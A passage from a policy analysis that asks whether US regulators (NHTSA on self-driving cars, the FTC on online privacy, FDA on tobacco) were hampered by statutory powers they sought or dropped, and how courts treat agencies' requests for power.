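| Early November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change their software | About 5 weeks |
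| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA announces a consent order, a binding settlement, with a $1.5 million penalty | Almost a year |

California could move first because Cruise needed permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which could suspend them immediately if it thought the cars were unsafe. NHTSA had been in a similar position with the EasyMile shuttles, but it had no Cruise permit to suspend. It could investigate and press for a recall. The recall repaired the software, but the cars were already off the road by then.

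Even California took three weeks to suspend Cruise's permits, partly because it lacked information. The state said that Cruise had at first shown officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman, and that they received the full recording only on October 13. Cruise disputed this account. If the state was right, it suspended the permits 11 days after seeing what had happened. Even if NHTSA had been able to issue a stop order, it could not have acted much sooner without getting the full facts sooner.

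The consent order dealt with the same problem. It penalized Cruise for leaving the dragging out of crash reports filed with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. It also required the company to report more about its operations for at least two years. Punishing bad reporting helps an agency act faster next time, but this penalty came a year later and did nothing to reduce the original danger.

California's suspension had no legal force in Arizona or Texas, where Cruise also operated. If Cruise had kept its cars running there, the missing federal power would have mattered a great deal, because NHTSA would have had no quick way to stop them. Cruise stopped voluntarily two days after the suspension, while under intense public scrutiny, but another company might not have.

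### Twenty-eight months on Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot needs no operating permit, because the law treats a Tesla as an ordinary car with a human driver. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside, and widened the investigation in June 2022. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

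The process took 28 months. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the original investigation, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to have played a part. At the same time, it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had kept crashing, and NHTSA's early tests of them had also raised concerns. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

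The broader problem remained unresolved more than two years later. In June 2026 two senators asked NHTSA to examine the crash statistics that Tesla publishes for Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system (Claims Journal, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*, 2026). In September a House Democrat urged the agency to act on misuse of both systems (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

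Autopilot is the strongest evidence that the missing power constrained NHTSA. The agency was concerned enough to investigate, but its ordinary procedure was slow, and neither Tesla nor any state solved the problem in the meantime. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot within days of an order, because it can change its cars' software remotely.

But NHTSA probably would not have issued one. The department had requested the power only for immediate dangers. Autopilot's dangers were spread across about two million cars and several years, and each crash also involved a driver who had stopped paying attention. Much of the investigation concerned how far the system's design encouraged drivers to do that. Officials needed two years to settle the question, so they might not have been ready to call the hazard imminent after two months.

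NHTSA could also have written a standard for how driver-assistance systems check that drivers are watching the road. In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes involving these systems, blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on them, and recommended that NHTSA regulate the systems. NHTSA had not replied by late June, according to Inside Global Tech. The agency could begin writing such a rule without going to Congress.

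### How much the missing stop order mattered

These episodes support the view that NHTSA's existing powers were adequate more strongly than the 2016 warnings would suggest. Cruise and Tesla both recalled vehicles without a formal order from NHTSA, and both could fix them with software. A remote update can reach every car in a fleet like Cruise's quickly, while owners of ordinary cars often never bring them in for a recall repair. In most of the emergencies, someone other than NHTSA also stopped the vehicles.

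People who thought the powers inadequate can reply that the outcome depended on luck. Uber and Cruise halted after terrible publicity, and Cruise did so only after a state had acted. States differ widely in how closely they supervise self-driving cars, and the NTSB found that many had no requirements for companies to meet before testing on public roads (NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*). In any of those states, a company that thought its car was safe could have refused to stop while NHTSA built its case.

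The agency's use of the power would also have depended on who led it. The leaders from 2017 to 2020 might have used a stop order against a small importer but seem unlikely to have used one against Tesla. Their successors, who issued the crash-reporting order within months, might have been more willing to do so. If so, any limits that resulted from dropping the request mainly affected the successors.

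### Robotaxis in 2026

A stop order would apply to many more vehicles now. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the leading robotaxi companies were selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week by July 2026.

The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2026 its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Waymo recalled thousands of them and suspended its freeway service, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The freeway suspension is another case of a company halting a risky operation itself.

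NHTSA had more trouble resolving another problem. On July 8 it wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that it had found "a clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, and some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or flashing lights. The agency described this as a failing in how the systems work rather than a rare accident.

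NHTSA nevertheless ordered nothing in its letter. Fischer points out that the agency named no company and set no standard, but told developers to bring proposed solutions to meetings with it and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to act. A stop order would be a clumsy remedy, because halting a whole fleet over blocked ambulances would also stop many cars that were driving normally. A clear standard for how cars should behave near emergency scenes would suit the problem better. NHTSA has had the power to write one throughout, if it can devise a sufficiently objective test.

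The agency now intends to write standards for how self-driving cars behave. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg that it would first seek comments on what such cars should be able to do and how to test them. He said it aimed to finish before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. At the end of July it announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of SAE, an engineering standards organisation, to help prepare a national standard. In the 2020 notice, NHTSA had said such standards might be premature. If it meets its target, the standards will arrive more than a decade after the 2016 policy described the gap.

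NHTSA's other work is meant to get more self-driving cars on the road. Its framework for automated vehicles, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced in April 2025, prioritises safety, innovation and commercial use. The agency has proposed removing requirements for brake pedals, windshield wipers and other features that a car without a human driver doesn't need. In June 2026 it also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme, which dated from the last days of the Biden administration. In the withdrawal notice, NHTSA said industry comments suggested few companies would join, and safety groups worried that a voluntary programme would not cover enough (Inside Global Tech).

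The changes to design standards may also leave NHTSA with less control. In July 2026 it granted Zoox a commercial exemption for up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, because they lack features that the standards require. As a condition of the exemption, NHTSA issues "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as Zoox's technology improves. Zoox therefore continues to need the agency's permission, much as the shuttle importers did. But NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says that once the standards change, companies may no longer need individual exemptions. A vehicle like Zoox's could then go on sale under self-certification, and NHTSA would have no exemption to attach such conditions to.

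A dispute with Tesla is already testing the agency's control over vehicles of this type. In September 2026 Techdirt, a technology news site, reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's use of its Cybercab robotaxi in Austin, Texas. Unlike Zoox, Tesla had not sought an exemption. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, said the investigation probably meant the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". Because Tesla has no exemption for NHTSA to withdraw, the agency must show that the vehicle breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect.

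### What Congress is considering

The department is again asking Congress for new safety requirements. In a letter of July 22, 2026, on its priorities for the next large transport law (US DOT (2026)), Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. A safety management system is an organised way for a company to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and check that its safeguards work. After Tempe, the NTSB urged Uber to finish setting one up. It believed such a system would have addressed all the safety problems it had found in Uber's testing.

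The letter also contained requests for wider deployment of self-driving cars and for a voluntary pilot programme that would override conflicting state laws. Fischer's account of the letter does not mention a stop order. The request shows that an administration that wants to promote the technology can still want some compulsory oversight, although the systems it wants would reduce hazards in advance and would not let NHTSA halt a fleet.

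As introduced in February, the main bill on robotaxis, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would bar companies from selling a self-driving vehicle without preparing a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, the methods for finding hazards, and how the system detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to turn the requirement into a safety standard.

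The company would have to show NHTSA its safety case only if the agency asked. The government would not approve the safety case before sale, and manufacturers would still certify their own vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks, who now runs the Center for Auto Safety, objected at a House hearing that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely (Smart Cities Dive). If officials have to ask, they may not know which safety case to request until after a crash.

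The requirement would still give NHTSA more power than it has now. Selling a vehicle without a safety case would break the law, and the agency could prove that violation much more easily than a defect in driving software. A company with a complete but unconvincing safety case would be harder to challenge, since the bill requires evidence supporting the manufacturer's own conclusion.

The bill includes no power to issue a stop order, and parts of it would weaken the arrangements that worked in earlier cases. It would replace the Standing General Order for self-driving vehicles with a new crash database. Companies would have to report a serious crash within 30 days of the crash or 10 days of learning about it, whichever is later. On that timetable, Cruise's report on its October 2 crash would not have been due until November 1, eight days after California suspended the company's permits. In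 written testimony on an earlier draft, Brooks (2026) also complained that the bill would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already does.

States would lose some powers as well. They could no longer require manufacturers to report these crashes to them, or ban the sale of a self-driving vehicle whose maker had prepared a safety case. They would still control traffic laws, registration and insurance. The text does not make clear whether a state could still suspend a robotaxi company's permits, as California did to take Cruise off the road. A court would have to decide whether a suspension amounted to a partial ban. If it did, Congress would have removed that power from the states without giving NHTSA an equivalent.

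A House subcommittee advanced the bill on February 10. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) called it bipartisan, but Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reported that the panel split along party lines over it. Supporters say self-driving cars could save lives by reducing human error, and that one national rule would let companies expand without meeting different demands in each state.

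Other bills are narrower. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act covers recall repairs, consumer education and many other subjects, but the contents list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) has no section on stop orders or safety cases. The BUILD America 250 Act would create federal rules for self-driving trucks, which a different agency oversees.

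A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California contains the closest thing to a stop order. It would let public officials issue "geofence notices" telling self-driving cars to keep out of an area during an emergency or a continuing safety hazard (Capitol Releases). A notice could last up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. They would also have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, and NHTSA could fine companies that broke the rules. The bill would help a fire crew whose street was full of stalled robotaxis, but it would not let NHTSA halt a company's whole fleet because of a software fault.

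Until Congress or NHTSA acts, much of the work falls to local governments. Aued wrote in October (*Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*, 2026) that cities and states were "filling the void" but that the federal government needed to set rules.

### The episodes against the five conditions

Autopilot comes closest to meeting all five conditions of the earlier test, and the main doubt is whether the agency would have used the power. The missing power in the table is a stop order, except in the row on safety reports, where it is the power to make those reports compulsory.

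| Episode | NHTSA wanted to act | Existing powers were too slow | The missing power would have been fast enough | NHTSA would have used it | Nobody else closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyMile shuttles, 2018 and 2020 | Yes | No, the import permits were enough | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Uber's test car, 2018 | Unclear | Probably | Only after the death | Unclear | No, Uber and Arizona stopped the tests |
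| Safety reports, 2020 | No | No, NHTSA could already demand reports | Not needed | No | Yes, many companies filed nothing |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | Yes, the recall took about five weeks | Yes, once NHTSA had the full facts | Unclear | No, California and Cruise acted |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2021 to 2023 | Yes | Yes, the recall took 28 months | Yes, if the hazard counted as imminent | Doubtful | Yes |
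| Waymo in construction zones, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No, Waymo suspended freeway service |
| Robotaxis at emergency scenes, 2026 | Yes | Partly, since no standard exists yet | Yes, but at the cost of halting whole fleets | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Tesla Cybercab, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Only if the cars posed an imminent hazard | Unclear | Unclear |

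## Online privacy: the US Federal Trade Commission withdraws its request in 2001

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, gave up its request in public and its chairman explained why, whereas NHTSA dropped its request for a stop order without saying so. In May 2000 a majority of the five commissioners who lead the FTC voted to ask Congress for a law on online privacy. In October 2001 a new chairman announced that he wasn't ready to support one. The results are easier to measure than NHTSA's because government auditors later counted the FTC's privacy cases.

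### What the FTC could do in 2000

The FTC's main power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The act does not mention privacy, but a website that promises to keep its customers' addresses private and then sells them has deceived people. By 2000 the FTC had brought several cases of this kind.

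It was much harder for the FTC to pursue a website that made no promises about privacy. The commissioners told Congress in the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) that they generally had no authority to make a site adopt a privacy policy unless the site was directed at children.

The FTC also couldn't fine a firm for a first violation of section 5. It could ask a court to forbid the practice, but most cases ended in a settlement, which became a binding order. The firm risked civil penalties only if it then broke the order.

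Writing rules might have solved both problems, since a firm that knowingly breaks an FTC rule can be fined for a first violation. But in 1975 and 1980 Congress had made the FTC's rule-writing procedure unusually slow, for instance by adding hearings with oral testimony. *Internet Privacy*, a 2019 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FTC had issued no rules under this procedure since 1980.

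The FTC had much stronger powers over children's data. In June 1998 it asked Congress for a law to protect that data, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) that October. Under COPPA, websites need a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The law also let the FTC write rules by the ordinary, faster procedure and seek fines from first offenders.

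### The survey and the request

For everyone else, the FTC had spent several years encouraging websites to regulate themselves. It judged sites by four principles: telling people what the site does with their information (notice), letting them refuse uses beyond the original one (choice), letting them see and correct what the site holds about them (access), and taking reasonable steps to protect that information (security).

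The FTC first surveyed websites in 1998 and found that 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. A majority of the commissioners chose in 1999 to give industry more time. In early 2000 the FTC surveyed a random sample of 335 sites and, separately, 91 of the 100 busiest.

| Finding in 2000 | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected personal information | 97% | 99% |
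| Posted at least one statement about privacy | 88% | 100% |
| Met the basic standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Met all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed the seal of a self-regulation programme | 8% | 45% |

Far more sites now posted something about privacy, but the statements often offered little protection. Some sites said they would share information only with the customer's consent, then counted a box they had already ticked at the end of a form as consent.

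The commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law. The law would require consumer websites to follow the four principles and let an agency set the details, such as what counted as adequate security, through ordinary rulemaking. The recommendation did not mention fines, but the power to write rules would probably have brought them, as it had under COPPA.

### The commissioners who disagreed

Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed" in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*. He detailed his objections in a speech a couple of weeks later, and his criticism of the survey was a good one. The FTC had checked only what sites disclosed about access and security, so a site with excellent security that never mentioned it would have failed. The FTC had also appointed a committee of 40 outside experts to define reasonable access and security, but they had disagreed widely about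 access, so the FTC was marking sites down on a standard that nobody had settled.

Swindle also complained that the majority had not estimated what a law would cost. The report cited an estimate that privacy fears had cost online retailers up to $2.8 billion in sales in 1999. Swindle replied that a shopper who avoided a website would most likely buy the same thing in an ordinary shop, so the economy as a whole lost much less. COPPA already seemed expensive. One lawyer expected it to cost her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year, and some small sites had stopped serving children.

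The commissioners disagreed less than the vote suggests. In *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, Leary agreed that "some legislation is appropriate" but thought that clear notice would be enough in most cases. Swindle wanted no law, but said that if Congress had to pass one, it should require only notice. Even a notice-only law would have helped the FTC a good deal, because every consumer website would have had to describe its practices and the FTC could have prosecuted any that described them falsely.

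### The chairman's reversal

Timothy Muris became chairman in 2001, after a new president took office. On October 4 he told a conference in Cleveland that it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation". He was speaking for himself, not the other commissioners, but the agency presented his plans as its new privacy agenda in a press release (FTC 2001).

Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, argued against a new law. He first cited the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which required financial firms to send their customers privacy notices and, he said, resulted in "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He also pointed to the expert committee's disagreements and doubted that websites should face different rules from shops, which collected more information. Nobody had good figures on the costs and benefits of a law, and he thought this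 mattered more now that the internet was growing more slowly.

Above all, he believed the FTC could do much more with the laws it had. "We need more law enforcement, not more laws," he said, and he promised to increase resources for privacy by 50%. His plans included a national do-not-call list, more cases against deceptive spam, and systematic checks on whether companies kept their privacy promises.

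The commission's two Democrats welcomed the enforcement but also wanted the law. Sheila Anthony wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* (2001) that Muris had not made the case for changing course and that industry as a whole was still failing to regulate itself. According to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*, Mozelle Thompson said that without a law, the FTC would go after companies that had made privacy promises, while companies that had made none would be "free to do what they want".

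### How good the reasons were in 2001

The financial notices were recent and relevant evidence, but they mainly showed that notices could fail, and notice was the part of the request that critics minded least. They were little help in judging whether Congress could require good security. In August 2001, two months before the speech, the FTC had proposed a security rule for financial firms under the same act. Each firm would have to run a security programme suited to its size and the sensitivity of its data. The FTC completed that rule the following May, so it evidently thought a flexible security requirement was workable in one large industry. Muris could have kept asking for the same requirement in other industries.

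Muris was right that the costs were unknown. The 2000 report had not analysed them, and the available estimates were poor. One study put the cost of new privacy laws to business at up to $30 billion. Sarah Andrews of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected that few such studies counted the sales businesses might gain if customers trusted them more. These doubts justified a delay, but Muris announced only a workshop on the financial notices and no study of what a privacy law would cost.

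His argument about shops supported a wider law at least as well as it supported no law.

Muris had a stronger case on enforcement. Eight months later, the FTC had formally proposed the do-not-call list, brought a series of spam cases and settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had accidentally revealed the email addresses of some users of its Prozac website. However, much of this work relied on special laws that Congress had already passed on telemarketing, credit reports, financial data and children. In the Lilly case, the FTC relied on the company's privacy policy, which had promised to protect the information. As Thompson had pointed out, the FTC would have no broken promise to rely on if a company had promised nothing.

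Given what people knew at the time, Muris had good reason to narrow the request, perhaps to security and a short standard notice, but weaker reason to drop it entirely.

### 101 cases and 17 fines

GAO found 101 internet privacy cases that the FTC had filed between July 2008 and June 2018. Nearly all ended in settlements.

| What the FTC alleged | Cases | Cases with a civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
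| Deception | 61 | 0 |
| Unfairness | 4 | 0 |
| Both deception and unfairness | 19 | 0 |
| A breach of COPPA, sometimes with deception | 15 | 15 |
| A breach of an earlier settlement | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 101 | 17 |

GAO could not confirm that its list was complete, and it left out cases under the credit reporting and financial privacy laws. But among the listed cases, the FTC collected a fine in every children's case and in none of the 84 that rested on section 5 alone. This is good evidence that it would have fined other first offenders if the law had let it, whereas it was doubtful that NHTSA would have used the power it lacked in the Autopilot case.

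The fines in children's privacy cases were small, though, averaging about $850,000. The largest was $4 million, which is little for a big technology company. The FTC could also make firms compensate consumers or give up their gains. Those orders, together with the penalties for broken settlements, came to $136.1 million, but $104.5 million of this was a single judgment that the FTC suspended because the defendants couldn't pay.

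Thompson's warning also mostly held up. At least 89 of the 101 cases included a claim of deception. But the FTC sometimes acted when a company hadn't broken a promise. In 2014 it accused LeapLab, a company that traded in personal data, of unfairly selling Social Security and bank account numbers to scammers.

### Whether going case by case worked

Most industry representatives GAO interviewed liked this approach. They said it let the FTC adapt to new business practices, whereas rules took years to write, soon became out of date and could discourage companies from trying new things. Some argued that each settlement also showed other companies what to avoid. An internet company added that outside audits, which could last 20 years, were a powerful tool for the FTC. GAO found that the FTC had required audits in 14 of the 101 cases.

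The former FTC commissioners GAO interviewed all disagreed, because they thought enforcement would work better alongside rules. Other supporters said rules would be clearer and treat companies more equally. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, had themselves complained about unclear standards when Wyndham, a hotel company, fought an FTC case over three data breaches. They told the court that the FTC's settlements left firms facing "vague, unknowable, and constantly changing" standards. The court ruled in 2015 that Wyndham had had fair warning.

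Rules can become outdated, which is the industry's best argument against them, but this is a weak argument against fines. Congress could have let the FTC fine first offenders under section 5 and continue working case by case.

### Facebook's two settlements

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public or sharing it. Users who chose "Friends Only", for example, did not know that apps their friends used could still collect their data. Facebook paid no fine, because the FTC could not impose one for a first violation. The company agreed to stop misleading people, get their consent before overriding their privacy settings, run a privacy programme and have outside assessors check it for 20 years. Once the order setting these terms became final in August 2012, Facebook could be fined up to $16,000 for each violation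 of it.

According to FTC (2019), Facebook broke the order within months. In late 2012 it removed a warning from its main privacy page that friends' apps could receive a user's data, although the apps still could. In April 2014 it said it would end this sharing, but it let existing apps continue for another year and some until at least June 2018. One developer that kept its access collected data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook said in April 2018 that up to 87 million people might be affected.

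In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, a record for a privacy case. The FTC had a basis for a civil penalty under section 5 only because Facebook was already under the first order. Misleading users about their friends' apps had carried no penalty in 2011, but under the order the same conduct carried a penalty of up to $42,530 per violation by 2019. At that rate, about 118,000 violations would add up to $5 billion, and more than 185 million people used Facebook every day in the United States and Canada alone.

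Supporters of the FTC's approach can see this as an example of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with a mild response first and a severe one when the company reoffended. Commissioner Christine Wilson, who voted for the settlement, had been Muris's chief of staff. Wilson (2019) linked the FTC's later privacy work to the early cases it brought under Muris, such as the one against Eli Lilly. But the threat of fines did not stop Facebook from repeating the conduct, and the penalty came more than nine years after the website changes that led to the first case.

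The missing power explains only the early part of that delay. From August 2012 the FTC could have sought fines, but it did not charge Facebook with any violation before 2018 despite many complaints, according to EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*. Outside checks didn't help either, as the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy programme while the violations were going on, Chopra (2019) noted in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. During those years the FTC lacked either the information or the will to act, and the 2000 proposal would not necessarily have supplied them. The proposal might well have changed the first case, because it would have required sites to offer people a choice before passing their data to others. The FTC could then perhaps have fined Facebook in 2011.

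In 2019, the commissioners also disagreed about how far the law limited them. Chairman Joe Simons said the Facebook settlement was the best the FTC could get with its limited authority, and called on Congress to pass a privacy law (Benton Institute's *FTC Chairman Simons*). Chopra believed Facebook's legal exposure was far greater than $5 billion, which was roughly a month of its revenue. He also pointed out that the FTC could reopen its own order and limit what data the company collected and used, without going to a trial court.

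### Limits that the courts added

In 2018 an appeals court weakened the orders the FTC relied on. The case concerned LabMD, a laboratory that had tested for cancer (Tjoflat, *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*). The FTC had found LabMD's data security so poor as to be unfair and ordered it to set up a "reasonable" security programme. The court held that the order was unenforceable because it "contains no prohibitions" and set a standard too vague for the FTC ever to prove a violation, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2018). The ruling did damage well beyond this case, because most of the FTC's existing data security settlements contained similar terms (Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018)).

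The 2000 proposal would probably have solved much of this problem for websites. An agency with power to define adequate security could have listed specific duties in a rule and then copied them into its orders. A rule that only repeated the word "reasonable" would have helped less. But the proposal would probably not have helped against LabMD, because it covered only consumer websites.

In a second ruling, in 2021, the Supreme Court overturned a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender, Scott Tucker (Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021)). The FTC had won the award under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows courts to issue injunctions. The justices held unanimously that this section does not let courts order refunds or make firms give up their profits. The FTC must now usually win an order in its own administrative proceedings before it goes to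 court for the money, which takes longer (Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021)).

The 2000 proposal would not have prevented this, because the FTC believed it could already obtain redress for consumers and listed this among its powers in that year's report. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* explains that courts widely agreed until 2019, when one appeals court reversed its earlier view. A privacy rule would have reduced the effect in privacy cases, since fines for breaking a rule do not depend on section 13(b). Now, a first offender under section 5 faces no fine, and the FTC can recover the firm's gains only by the slower route.

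### Asking again

By March 2012, more than ten years after Muris's speech, the FTC was again recommending that Congress consider a general privacy law. It is uncertain whether Congress would have passed one in the meantime, but eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* (2001) reported that most people following the issue had expected a vote, probably in 2002. The FTC could also have tried to write a privacy rule through its own slow procedure, and even a rule that took five years would have been in place before Facebook's first settlement.

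In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, wrote privacy rules for internet providers. Congress repealed them in 2017 before they took effect. In 2019 GAO urged Congress to consider passing a general privacy law and giving the agency in charge the ordinary rule-making procedure and the power to fine first violations. Congress had not enacted such a law as of February 2026, according to the status note published with GAO's *Internet Privacy* (2019).

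## How a request for power can be used against the agency in court

Muris gave policy reasons for opposing a privacy law, and the officials who removed the stop order from the policy on self-driving cars cited barriers to progress. An agency may also have a legal reason to stop asking for a power, because a company could later quote the request in court as an admission that the agency lacks it. This risk matters most when an existing statute is worded loosely enough for the agency to argue that it already covers a new product.

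Courts have held requests for power against agencies less than this worry suggests. They have been much harder on agencies that told Congress they had no power.

### Two agencies that asked and were refused

In 1950 the Supreme Court decided the case of Wong Yang Sung, a Chinese sailor whom immigration officials wanted to deport for overstaying his shore leave. The officials had not followed the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets standards for federal agencies' hearings, because they believed it did not cover deportations. After losing an earlier case on the point, the government had asked Congress for an exemption. Committees in both houses supported one, but Congress adjourned without passing it.

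Wong's side argued that the request showed the government knew it was wrong. The justices refused to draw that conclusion, writing that public policy requires agencies to "feel free to ask legislation" that would settle such disputes. They did not count the request in the government's favour either, and the government lost on the text of the act.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked Congress for power over cable television, didn't get it, regulated cable anyway and won in court. In 1959 it decided that cable systems were neither broadcasters nor common carriers (such as telephone companies), the main categories it regulated, and said it would seek a new law. The Senate debated a bill but sent it back to committee. The industry grew from about 550 known systems in 1959 to 1,847 by late 1965, and the FCC gradually began to regulate it under existing law. In 1966 the FCC again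 asked Congress for clearer authority.

Cable companies near San Diego argued that the FCC's requests for authority over cable showed that it had none. In 1968 the Supreme Court said the requests were not decisive, because they reflected the FCC's uncertainty about its powers and its understandable wish for more detailed guidance. The Court upheld the FCC's authority over cable to the extent the agency needed it to regulate broadcasting.

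### What FDA had told Congress about tobacco

In August 1996 FDA issued rules to keep tobacco away from children and teenagers. The rules banned sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check photo ID for buyers under 27, and restricted vending machines and advertising. FDA reasoned that nicotine was a drug, because it affects the body, and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it.

The FDA was relying on a 1938 law that it had never used in this way. The agency's predecessor had announced in 1914 that it could not regulate tobacco unless the seller made health claims, and FDA officials told Congress much the same in 1965, 1972 and 1988. In 1983 an assistant health secretary testified that his department had no authority to regulate tobacco, "nor are we seeking such authority".

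The tobacco companies sued, and they won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. Justice O'Connor, writing for a 5–4 majority, began with the 1938 law. It allows drugs and devices on the market only if they are safe for their intended use, and FDA had found cigarettes extremely dangerous. She reasoned that if the law covered cigarettes, FDA would have to ban them, which Congress plainly did not want.

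O'Connor then noted that Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, which among other things required warnings on packets and banned broadcast advertising. Congress passed these laws while FDA was saying it had no power over tobacco. In the majority's view, Congress had therefore "effectively ratified" FDA's position.

FDA's old statements did not bind it by themselves. O'Connor accepted that an agency may change its reading of a statute, and wrote that the majority was not relying on the many tobacco bills Congress had rejected. But she mentioned both the statements and the bills later in the opinion, when explaining why the court would not defer to FDA's new reading. An agency's lawyer could reasonably conclude that both had somewhat weakened FDA's case.

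Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that cigarettes fit the wording of the 1938 law, which covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". He read the later tobacco laws as leaving the question of FDA's power unchanged, and thought FDA had good reasons for changing its mind. Three other justices agreed with him, so the case was close and the history may have mattered a good deal.

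FDA was hurt by its statements denying that it had authority, not by requests for it. In 1964 the health secretary had even urged Congress not to put smoking products under the 1938 law, because doing so might outlaw cigarettes. Not asking for the power did nothing to protect FDA in 2000. Other agencies face a difficulty because saying they need a power usually implies that they lack it. The 1950 and 1968 rulings protect an agency that asks Congress to settle a real doubt, but they offer less protection to one that says flatly, year after year, that it has no authority while Congress writes other laws on that basis.

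Congress gave FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009, nine years after the ruling, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. Of the powers discussed so far, this is the one whose absence most clearly constrained a regulator. FDA wanted to act and had already written the rules, so it would almost certainly have used the power. Other efforts, such as a 1992 law that pushed states to ban sales to minors, closed only part of the gap.

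The harm from the delay is harder to measure. FDA estimated that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, but its rules were meant to stop teenagers from starting, and most of the deaths they could have prevented would have come decades later.

### Major questions and the end of Chevron deference

In ruling against FDA, O'Connor also said she did not believe Congress would have handed an agency a decision of such "economic and political significance" in so obscure a way. Later courts developed this reasoning into the major questions doctrine. When an agency claims an extraordinary power over a large part of the economy, it must show clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a vague phrase. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 against a plan to restructure electricity generation, and in 2023 against the forgiveness of about $430 billion in student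 loans.

Judges applying the doctrine consider the history of the claimed power as well as its breadth. A company can therefore use an agency's old statements as evidence of what the statute means and also as evidence that the agency is claiming a new power. A past request to Congress for the power is weaker evidence of novelty than a statement that the agency lacked it, but a company could still use the request to show that the claim is new.

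The other change concerned ordinary disputes over unclear statutes. For 40 years, courts followed a rule from a 1984 case involving the oil company Chevron. If a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if they would have read it differently. The rule did not protect FDA's tobacco regulations, because the majority found that Congress's intention was clear.

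In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. Before the ruling, an agency could tell Congress it lacked a power, later change its mind, and still receive deference. Now it has to persuade a judge, who can count its earlier position against it.

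### The SEC's changing account of its power over crypto

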